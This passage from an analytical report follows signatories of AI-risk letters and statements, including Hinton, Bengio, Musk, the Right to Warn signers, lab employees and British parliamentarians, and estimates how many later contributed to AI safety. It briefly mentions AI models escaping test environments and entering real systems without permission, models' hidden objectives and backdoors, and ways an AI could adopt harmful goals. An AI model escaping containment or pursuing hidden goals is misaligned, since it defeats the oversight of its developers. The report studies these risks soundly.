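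| Demis Hassabis | Co-founded DeepMind (2010) | Led Google DeepMind | In dispute |
| Dario Amodei | Helped to select safety grants (2015); co-founded Anthropic (2021) | Testified to the Senate (July 2023); led Anthropic; signed *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) | Already active, and in dispute |

### Russell, Hinton and Bengio

Russell's prior involvement is the easiest to establish. In May 2014 he and three physicists, including Stephen Hawking, warned in a British newspaper that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be a terrible mistake. He signed the research priorities letter eight months later. In July 2015 he won a grant to study how AI systems could learn what people want by watching them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Anyone who had read the 2014 article would already have expected him to stay in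 the field, so his signature added little evidence that he would.

What Hinton did after signing depends on which signature we count from. He was an early signatory of the 2015 letter while working for Google, but for the next eight years he was known for neural network research, not safety work. His departure from Google became public on 1 May 2023. He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. The Statement on AI Risk appeared four weeks later with his name at the top.

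Hinton would therefore count as a late contributor in a study of the 2015 letter, but as already active in a study of the 2023 statement. Signing probably did not cause his contribution in either case. Hinton said that recent progress had changed his mind about how soon AI might become more intelligent than people. Leaving Google was a significant step, but at 75 he risked much less of his career than a young researcher would have.

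Bengio is the best example of a signer who later made a major contribution. He signed the pause letter in late March 2023, and that November the British government announced that he would chair what became the International AI Safety Report. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI that can help scientists without pursuing goals of its own.

He had already argued for something similar two years earlier. In May 2023 he recommended forbidding AI systems, for the time being, from pursuing goals in the real world, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). He also described how an AI system might come to have harmful goals:

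- A malicious person could give it one.
- Its developers could specify a goal badly.
- It could adopt a harmful subgoal on the way to a harmless goal.
- Something like evolution could favour systems that act selfishly.

Bengio has said that ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made him take the risk much more seriously. That would explain his signature, the recommendation and LawZero even if signing had no effect. The pause letter may have helped him be appointed by making him better known as a critic of the AI race, but the government choosing a chair had other reasons to pick one of the world's most cited computer scientists.

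Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, are all on the list of early signatories printed with the 2015 letter. LeCun did not sign the Statement on AI Risk, and he became one of the best-known critics of the idea that AI threatens humanity's survival. Nobody could have told from the 2015 signatures which of the three would later campaign about the danger and which would dispute it.

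### Musk and two co-founders of xAI

Musk was one of the most prominent signatories of the pause letter. He had registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about three weeks before the letter became public, so he was preparing to compete with the leading laboratories while asking them to pause. He launched the company in July.

On the public evidence, Musk appears to have kept to the letter's wording, but he added a competitor to a race that the letter described as out of control. The pause would have lasted until at least late September, and xAI released its first model in November. The company's own test results placed that model below GPT-4, the letter's threshold. No laboratory paused, although the letter asked all of them to.

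Some critics suspected that Elon Musk wanted a pause so that he could catch up. The dates fit that suspicion, but they also fit a sincere wish for a pause and a decision to compete if it failed. Either way, founding xAI does not count as an active contribution to AI safety. His 2015 gift counts as one, but he made it eight years before the pause letter, so it cannot be a result of signing.

Babuschkin and Wu may have signed the Statement on AI Risk after joining xAI. The Center for AI Safety lists each of them as "Co-Founder, xAI". If they were already at the company when they signed, they are not examples of people who signed a warning and then went to build the technology.

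Babuschkin and Wu now appear near the top of the list, but neither was near the top in a copy from 31 May 2023, the day after the statement's release. In October 2024 the Center for AI Safety still listed Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist and Mustafa Suleyman as head of Inflection AI, although both had left those jobs that spring, so it may rarely update titles. If so, Babuschkin and Wu were probably already at xAI when they signed. They could also have signed earlier and asked for a new title, since a few entries did change.

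The order matters because a person who signs as a co-founder of xAI is stating a concern about work they have already chosen to do, not changing course. Babuschkin left xAI in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would support safety research, so a study that ended in 2024 would have missed his later contribution.

### Executives who warn about AI and build it

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the Statement on AI Risk, and their companies have since trained and released much more powerful models. Their defence is that the statement did not call for them to stop. DW noted on the day the statement was published that it did not specify how to reduce the risk of extinction or who should be responsible. A person can believe both that a technology is dangerous and that careful companies should be among those developing it.

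This defence answers the charge of breaking a promise, but it would work for almost any conduct, which is a weakness of such a general text. The 2015 letter shows this weakness even more clearly. It asked only for more research, and the Future of Life Institute lists Jen-Hsun Huang, the head of Nvidia, among its prominent signatories. Nvidia went on to supply most of the chips used to train frontier models, which is consistent with the letter.

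The executives can also argue that stopping alone would achieve little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of them puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if every company continues, 9% if only their own company stops, and 2% if all stop. This executive could keep building and call for a joint halt without contradiction, because stopping alone would reduce the risk by 1 percentage point and a joint halt would reduce it by 8.

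But by the same figures, a joint halt is worth eight times as much as stopping alone, so the executive should be willing to give up a lot to bring one about. How much they do to make coordination more likely is therefore better evidence of their concern than whether they keep training models.

Altman's record on AI regulation is mixed. On 16 May 2023 he told the Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. The same month he threatened to take OpenAI out of Europe because he thought the EU's planned rules went too far, then partly withdrew the threat, as DW reported. Two years later he agreed with a senator that a heavy-handed European-style system of prior approval would be disastrous. By July 2026 he was discussing with the White House the need to slow down, and OpenAI had endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*. His 2023 signature would not have helped predict these changes.

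Amodei had been involved the longest. In 2015 he advised Open Philanthropy on the Future of Life Institute's first safety grants, though he is not among the 112 early signatories printed with that year's letter. He recommended 11 proposals for the second round of review. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that ten advanced, probably because of his support, and that four of those received funding. A study that treated everyone missing from the printed list as uninvolved would have misclassified him.

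The argument over what AI executives should sign resumed after the Statement on Superintelligence. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*, a forum post, notes that Musk and Hassabis had said they would slow down if they could, and that Amodei had wished for more time. The post argues that these remarks are close to the statement's position and that employees should press their leaders to sign. It also calls the executives' belief that coordination could never happen "awfully convenient", given how much money and status they would lose by slowing down.

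One reply to the post was that people dislike calling for something they consider very unlikely. Another was that an executive who signs a call for collective action but doesn't intend to act alone will look like a hypocrite. The person who raised this wanted the text to make clear that any commitment would apply only if the world coordinated.

That change would remove one reason for refusing, but the executives' remarks differ from the statement more than the post suggests. Someone who wishes for more time may want only a short delay, whereas the statement is a call for a ban with no fixed end. *Pacing the Frontier* is much closer to what the executives had said, though Amodei was the only one of the three laboratory heads on its first-day list.

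### Why famous cases do not give a rate

Two of the nine people in the table (about 22%), Hinton and Bengio, became active around the time they signed. That share can't be generalised to all signatories, because these nine are well known partly for what they did after signing. Journalists wrote about Bengio's new organisation and Musk's new company, but they rarely cover a professor who signed the pause letter and went on teaching. The nine also had opportunities that few other signatories have, such as chairing an international report.

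Even nine signatories drawn at random would be too few to estimate precisely how often signatories become newly active. If two of the nine did, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 60%.

The 2015 letter is the best basis for estimating what share of signers later contributed, because a grants programme followed it within months and the organisers published every winner's name.

### The 2015 letter and the grants that followed

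After Musk's gift in January 2015, the Future of Life Institute invited applications for research on robust and beneficial AI. On 1 July, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) named 37 winning teams from nearly 300 applicants. The teams were to share about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy. The institute later reported the total as $6.5 million.

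Of the 37 lead researchers who won grants, 17 (46%) were among the 112 early signatories. The full share of signatories may be higher, because some of the other 20 could have signed later. Those 17 made up 15% of the early signatories. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time the letter appeared in print, so at most 20 of the remaining 6,900 or so (0.3%) won a grant.

Early signatories were therefore at least 50 times as likely as later ones to win a grant. Selection surely explains most of this gap. The early signatories were largely senior AI researchers and people from the few organisations that worked on AI risk, whereas the later ones included artists, students and film-makers who would never have applied. It would be fairer to compare signatories with non-signatories among the 300 or so applicants, but Open Philanthropy could not share the rejected proposals.

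Many of the winners were not new to the subject. The job titles printed with the letter show earlier involvement for five of the 17:

- Nick Bostrom directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.
- Benja Fallenstein and Katja Grace worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.
- Bart Selman had co-chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI.
- Francesca Rossi co-chaired a committee on AI's impact and ethics.

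Russell is the sixth. Paul Christiano, who signed as a graduate student, is the seventh, because he had already written papers with researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. At least three winners who were not early signatories, Seth Baum, Anna Salamon and Kaj Sotala, had also worked on AI risk for years. This brings the total to at least 10 of the 37 (27%), and a thorough search of publications would probably find more.

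At most ten of the 112 early signatories (9%) were therefore newcomers who won a grant. This count leaves out anyone who did safety work with other funding or none.

The largest grant, $1.5 million or about a fifth of all the money, was to go to Bostrom's institute, which had existed since 2005, for a joint centre with Cambridge. The Oxford Martin School expected the grant to make the institute the largest in the world working on the problem (*£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence*, 2015). At the other end of the scale, Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported a grant of $49,310 to help pay a part-time researcher on an existing project.

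Open Philanthropy, which contributed $1,186,000, later considered which projects would have happened anyway. In its 2017 review, it sorted most of the projects into groups. The last row of the table assumes that the groups do not overlap.

| Grants | Open Philanthropy's assessment |
|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| 9 | Promising, and unlikely to have happened without the programme |
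| 6 | Policy and strategy projects, some of which would probably have happened anyway |
| 8 | People or groups in effective altruism who were somewhat likely to do similar work anyway |
| 2 | Training in reasoning skills, likely to be valuable |
| 8 | Not assessed individually |

On this assessment, the programme clearly added nine projects and perhaps many more. Open Philanthropy had little confidence in these judgements because it had not examined the projects in depth. It was also assessing its own grant with the help of Daniel Dewey, who had been closely involved in running the programme and had signed the letter early.

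By then, a year and a half into the projects, the Future of Life Institute had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grant holders had organised or attended, or about 1.2 papers and 2.4 workshops per project. But Open Philanthropy had become more worried that some researchers were using the label "safety research" for work they would have done anyway. Such papers should not count as active contributions, but a simple count of papers would include them.

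Many of the grants were also small, around $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy thought was less than the cost of one graduate student. A professor could hold such a grant without giving up much other work. Moshe Vardi received $69,000 to hold a one-day meeting on AI and jobs. Under this report's grading, most of these projects would be medium-cost contributions and a few low-cost.

It is also unclear how much the letter influenced Musk's donation. The 2015 announcement said he gave after seeing so many leading researchers agree, and quoted him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) instead credited its Puerto Rico conference, held the week before the letter's release, with launching the year's work. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds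 $10M research programme on safe and beneficial* (2015) also connected the gift to the conference, where Musk could have heard the same views from many of the same people.

If the letter helped bring in the money, comparing signatories with non-signatories would understate its effect, because the grants also went to people who had not signed early and may never have signed. For example, if a letter led to a fund that supported one project by each of ten signatories and ten similar non-signatories, both groups would become more active by the same amount. The difference between them would be zero, even though the letter produced 20 projects.

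An official at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American computer science, later contacted Russell, an established safety researcher, partly because of the letter. Russell then argued for including language similar to the letter's in one of the agency's calls for proposals, according to Open Philanthropy. The funding would have been open to applicants whether or not they had signed.

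## What laboratory employees and legislators did after signing

Some groups of signatories are small or well documented enough that researchers can track even their lesser-known members. They include the 13 people who signed the Right to Warn letter, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and British parliamentarians who backed a campaign for binding AI regulation.

### The Right to Warn signatories

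Thirteen current and former employees signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024, and seven of them gave their names. Of those seven, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind listed a current employer, while four of the six anonymous signatories still worked at OpenAI. The signatories whose later work we can trace are therefore mostly former employees.

| Person | Before signing | After signing |
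|---|---|---|
| Jacob Hilton | Studied truthfulness in language models at OpenAI; joined the Alignment Research Center, a safety non-profit (2023) | Continued his research there, including work on hidden backdoors in models (2024) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI; resigned (April 2024) | Founded the AI Futures Project; co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027* (2025) |
| Ramana Kumar | Safety research at DeepMind, including work on how AI systems learn the wrong goals (2022) | Not established |
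| Neel Nanda | Interpretability research at Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Continued this research at Google DeepMind |
| William Saunders | Safety research at OpenAI; resigned (February 2024) | Testified to the US Senate (September 2024); at Anthropic by July 2026 |
| Carroll Wainwright | Built a test of whether AI agents avoid harmful side effects (2019); alignment work at OpenAI | Not established |
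| Daniel Ziegler | Early work at OpenAI on training models from human feedback (2019); safety research at Redwood Research | Co-wrote an Anthropic study on finding models' hidden objectives (2025) |

All seven had worked on safety before the letter, so none became newly active after signing it. At least five (71%) kept contributing. Kumar and Wainwright may have kept contributing too, in ways that are harder to find. For all 13 signatories, the rate of later contribution could be anywhere from 38%, if only those five contributed, to 100%.

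As with Stuart Russell, knowing that these seven people signed adds little to what one could already infer from their careers. Two of them did change the kind of work they did, Saunders from research to public testimony and Kokotajlo from forecasting inside a company to running his own organisation. But both had left OpenAI before the letter came out, and Kokotajlo took his biggest risk when he left, by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company even though he expected to lose his shares. The letter probably made it easier for Senate staff to find Saunders.

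The July 2026 copy of *Pacing the Frontier* lists both Saunders and Ziegler under Anthropic. Ziegler was probably already working with the company when he signed the 2024 letter, because he had co-written one of its papers that January. Saunders appears to have returned to a frontier laboratory after leaving one. This is consistent with the letter, which asked companies to protect critics but did not ask anyone to avoid those companies. His entry has no job title, so it doesn't show whether his new job counts as safety work.

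### Pacing the Frontier after four months

At least two of the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day had resigned with public warnings by early October 2026.

Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September, six weeks after the statement's release, that he was leaving Anthropic. His entry is several hundred places down the list and gives only his name and employer, so nobody could have picked him out from it. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that his post on X drew more than 125 million views. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees must stay for six before they receive any shares.

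Coxon is the clearest example of a newly active signatory. He had spent about three years making AI more capable through work on pretraining, the stage at which models are trained on vast amounts of data. He told Axios that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, according to Mint, so he was warning about where the race would lead.

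There is little reason to think that signing made him resign. Mint noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which their models escaped from test environments or got into real computer systems without permission. Growing worry about such incidents could explain why he signed and why he resigned.

His later conduct is harder to assess. On 9 November he told an audience at Stanford University that his remaining shares in OpenAI were "blood money" but that he liked money. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that a few days later he promised to give their full value to AI safety organisations, which he did not name. On 19 November he spoke outside Anthropic's headquarters, where protesters were calling for a ban on AI that builds its own successors. He told reporters that he planned to work for a non-profit and that only political action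 would slow the companies.

Coxon's resignation and public warning count as a high-cost contribution, although nobody outside knows how much the lost shares would have been worth. The donation and the non-profit job should count only once they happen. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reported that he told the Stanford audience he was not sure he had been right to leave, might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and could go back to a laboratory. A study that followed him for only two months would have recorded him as having left the industry for good.

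David Robinson, the second to resign, signed as a member of OpenAI's safety systems team. He had led its transparency work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He had been at the company for three and a half years and written the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he argued that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) covers both the essay and the reply.

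Robinson already worked on safety, so his essay is a new kind of contribution from him. His resignation also ended his work on OpenAI's safety reports. For people like him, a study should count the public warning, not the departure, as the contribution, because leaving a safety job without comment would reduce the amount of safety work.

Other signatories spoke out without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment methods, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, thought it was new for key people still at the company to endorse such a warning. Publicly agreeing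 that one's employer has no plan carries some career risk. However, Hubinger had already worked on alignment for years, so his case is weak evidence of what signing predicts for newcomers.

### Signatories and their colleagues

Several safety researchers publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic in one week of February 2026, before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, as Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up*. One of them was Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic. Some resignations would therefore probably have followed that summer even without the statement.

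A rough calculation can suggest whether signatories were more likely than their colleagues to resign in this way. Two of the 867 people named on the first-day list is 0.23%. By Trask's count, about 25,000 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not signed by that evening. If they had resigned with public warnings at the same rate, there would have been

25,000 × 0.0023 ≈ 58 such resignations.

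Journalists would almost certainly have noticed dozens of such resignations, so named signatories were probably more likely to leave with a public warning. But the signatories' rate is based on only two cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 0.8%. At the lower end, we would expect only about seven such resignations among the other employees, which would be easy to overlook, especially if the people were less senior or wrote for smaller audiences.

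The comparison is also unfair because the people who did not sign include salespeople and office staff, who have less to reveal about safety and would attract less attention if they quit. Safety researchers are probably more likely than other staff both to sign and to resign in protest. A better test would compare signatories with non-signatories of similar seniority on the same teams.

Four months is too short to judge whether signers went on to contribute. A safety paper can take longer than that to write, and moves between teams at the same company are rarely reported. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and employees usually cannot sell until some months after a company goes public. Some may postpone leaving until then, and others may be able to make a large donation or take a lower-paid safety job only after they sell. A count at the end of 2026 would miss both groups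 and over-represent people like Coxon, who left a company they had joined too recently to own any of its shares.

### Project Maven

An older employee letter gives some idea of what a longer follow-up might find. In April 2018, Google employees asked the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. More than 4,000 eventually signed. The letter concerned military use rather than the risks of advanced AI, but like the 2026 statement, it spread among colleagues at a company that builds the technology.

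About a dozen employees resigned over Maven that spring. Even if all of them had signed, they would have been only 0.3% of the signatories, close to the 0.23% known so far for *Pacing the Frontier*. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Other signatories then had less reason to leave, so the low number of resignations does not show that they cared little.

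Google employees kept organising after the letter succeeded. In November 2018 about 20,000 Google workers walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment, and in 2021 some employees launched a union. Meredith Whittaker helped organise both the opposition to Maven and the walkout. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, later campaigned against autonomous weapons with Stop Killer Robots.

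The Maven letter may have given some employees contacts and practice that they used again, much as canvassing did for antislavery petitioners. But Whittaker had already co-founded the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, in 2017. And even if every signatory joined the walkout, about 16,000 walkout participants had not signed the letter, so signing was not the first step for most participants.

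In a similar dispute at Google in 2026, Alex Turner, who had worked on alignment at Google DeepMind for more than two years, gathered support from more than 250 employees for a petition about a Pentagon deal and sent the laboratory's leaders a 25-page alternative proposal. He resigned in July because he thought the deal lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*. Google said it still opposed using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

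Turner was already a safety researcher when he organised the petition and made his proposal, both of which were active contributions before he resigned. The other 250 or so signatories may have done nothing beyond signing, so the organiser's career is weak evidence of how such a petition affects the people who sign it.

### British parliamentarians

Since late 2024, ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, has asked members of the British legislatures to sign a three-paragraph statement. Signatories note that leading scientists and company heads want reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. They also state that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI.

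The most detailed account of the results is an assessment that lgonza and a co-author wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum. Both belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, which they declared as a conflict of interest. ControlAI supplied much of their data and could comment on the draft.

| Measure | Figure | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Parliamentarians briefed | More than 150 | ControlAI |
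| Meetings | More than 160 by May 2026 | lgonza, using campaign data |
| Signatories | 125 by 5 May 2026 | lgonza, using campaign data |
| Signatories in the House of Commons or House of Lords | 93 | lgonza, using campaign data |
| Signatories in the devolved legislatures | 32 | lgonza, using campaign data |
| Share who signed after a meeting, if not already supporters | 48.5% | lgonza, using campaign data |
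| Signatories | More than 125 in July 2026 | Fortune (2026) |

Outsiders can check many of the names because the campaign displays supporters on its website, but they have to rely on the campaign's own count of briefings. lgonza and their co-author put the signatories at about 8.9% of all parliamentarians. That seems too high, because they appear to have divided the signatories from every legislature by the membership of Westminster alone. The 93 signatories at Westminster are about 6% of its roughly 1,450 members.

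If 48.5% of 160 meetings produced a signatory, meetings would account for about 78 signatories, and the other 47 or so would have signed in other ways, such as by email. This second group may have needed less persuading, so they might also have been more likely to act later whether or not they signed.

#### What the signatories did next

The House of Lords then held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk, and a committee approved another for the Commons' second debating chamber. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a supporter of the campaign, tabled an amendment to a government cyber security bill. He drafted the amendment with help from ControlAI, and it would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it, including the signatories John McDonnell and Desmond Swayne. The Commons had not yet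 considered it when lgonza and their co-author wrote.

About 46 of the 93 Westminster signatories sit in the Commons. Between 4% and 24% of them co-sponsored the amendment, depending on whether only McDonnell and Swayne or all 11 sponsors were signatories. Co-sponsoring mostly means adding one's name to someone else's text, so under this report's definition it is closer to signing again than to an active contribution. Drafting the amendment, as Sobel did, would count as an active contribution.

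The debates are also weaker evidence than they seem, because several signatories already worked on AI policy. Viscount Camrose is a former minister for AI. Lord Clement-Jones chaired a Lords committee on AI in 2017–18, and Baroness Kidron had long campaigned on children's safety online. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* named Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Lord Goldsmith, a former environment minister, as leaders of the campaign's effort to secure regulation. All five would probably have spoken about AI in Parliament without signing, though perhaps not about extinction.

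A researcher could go well beyond these examples by counting each signatory's parliamentary speeches and questions about the risks of advanced AI in the year before signing and the year after. Hansard, the official report of debates, identifies every speaker, and Parliament publishes written questions with the date and the name of the member who asked.

About half of the politicians the campaign met who were not already supporters did not sign, and they make an unusually good comparison group because they heard the same briefing as the signers. Comparing the two groups' later speeches would help separate the effect of the briefing from what signing indicates about a politician. With about 80 people in each group, a study would probably detect a difference between 30% and 10% speaking later, but not one between 15% and 10%. It could not show that signing caused the difference, because the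 signers may have found the briefing more convincing.

Such a study should grade parliamentary work strictly, because speaking in debates is part of a politician's job and staff can draft a written question in minutes. Voting against one's own party carries more political risk. In October 2011, for example, 81 Conservative MPs defied their party's instructions and voted for a referendum on EU membership. The People's Pledge, a campaign for that referendum, won the support of 87 MPs in its first year. Comparing the two lists would show how many of the pledge's supporters took that risk, though some may have signed only after the vote.

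Elections will also interrupt any follow-up of MPs. The Conservative Environment Network once had more than 130 MPs but had only 49 after the 2024 election. An MP who loses their seat can no longer speak in the Commons, so a study should count only the time each signatory spent in Parliament.

### From a public signature to volunteering

Members of the public, who make up most of the longest lists, are much harder to follow. ControlAI's mailing list gives a partial figure for one very small act, emailing a politician. The list has more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in Britain, and the British subscribers have sent politicians more than 10,000 emails. About 20% of British subscribers took part if each sender wrote once, and fewer did if some wrote several times. The campaign estimates that these emails brought in 5 to 10 of its parliamentary signatories, or one for every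 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

Subscribing to a mailing list differs from signing a statement, and sending a prepared email takes too little effort to count as an active contribution. A Greenpeace campaign before the 2024 British election is a closer parallel because it collected pledges. The campaign gathered 223,737 pledges to vote with the climate in mind, and supporters sent 10,315 emails to candidates, about one for every 22 pledges. It also trained 2,500 volunteers, equal to 1.1% of the number of people who pledged. Many of those volunteers collected the pledges, so they were active before most people signed. The share who pledged first and volunteered afterwards was probably well below 1%.

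Protests against AI development have drawn few people so far. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, as saying that its protests are often very small because people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Even if 200 people protested and all had signed the Statement on Superintelligence, they would be only 0.3% of the 71,390 people on its list in July 2026.

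Individuals can still go further when turnout is small. Michael Trazzi attended a short PauseAI protest, found it too easy to ignore, and later spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. To learn how often signing a statement leads to comparable action, groups such as PauseAI could ask new volunteers whether and when they signed one, and what they had done for the cause before signing.
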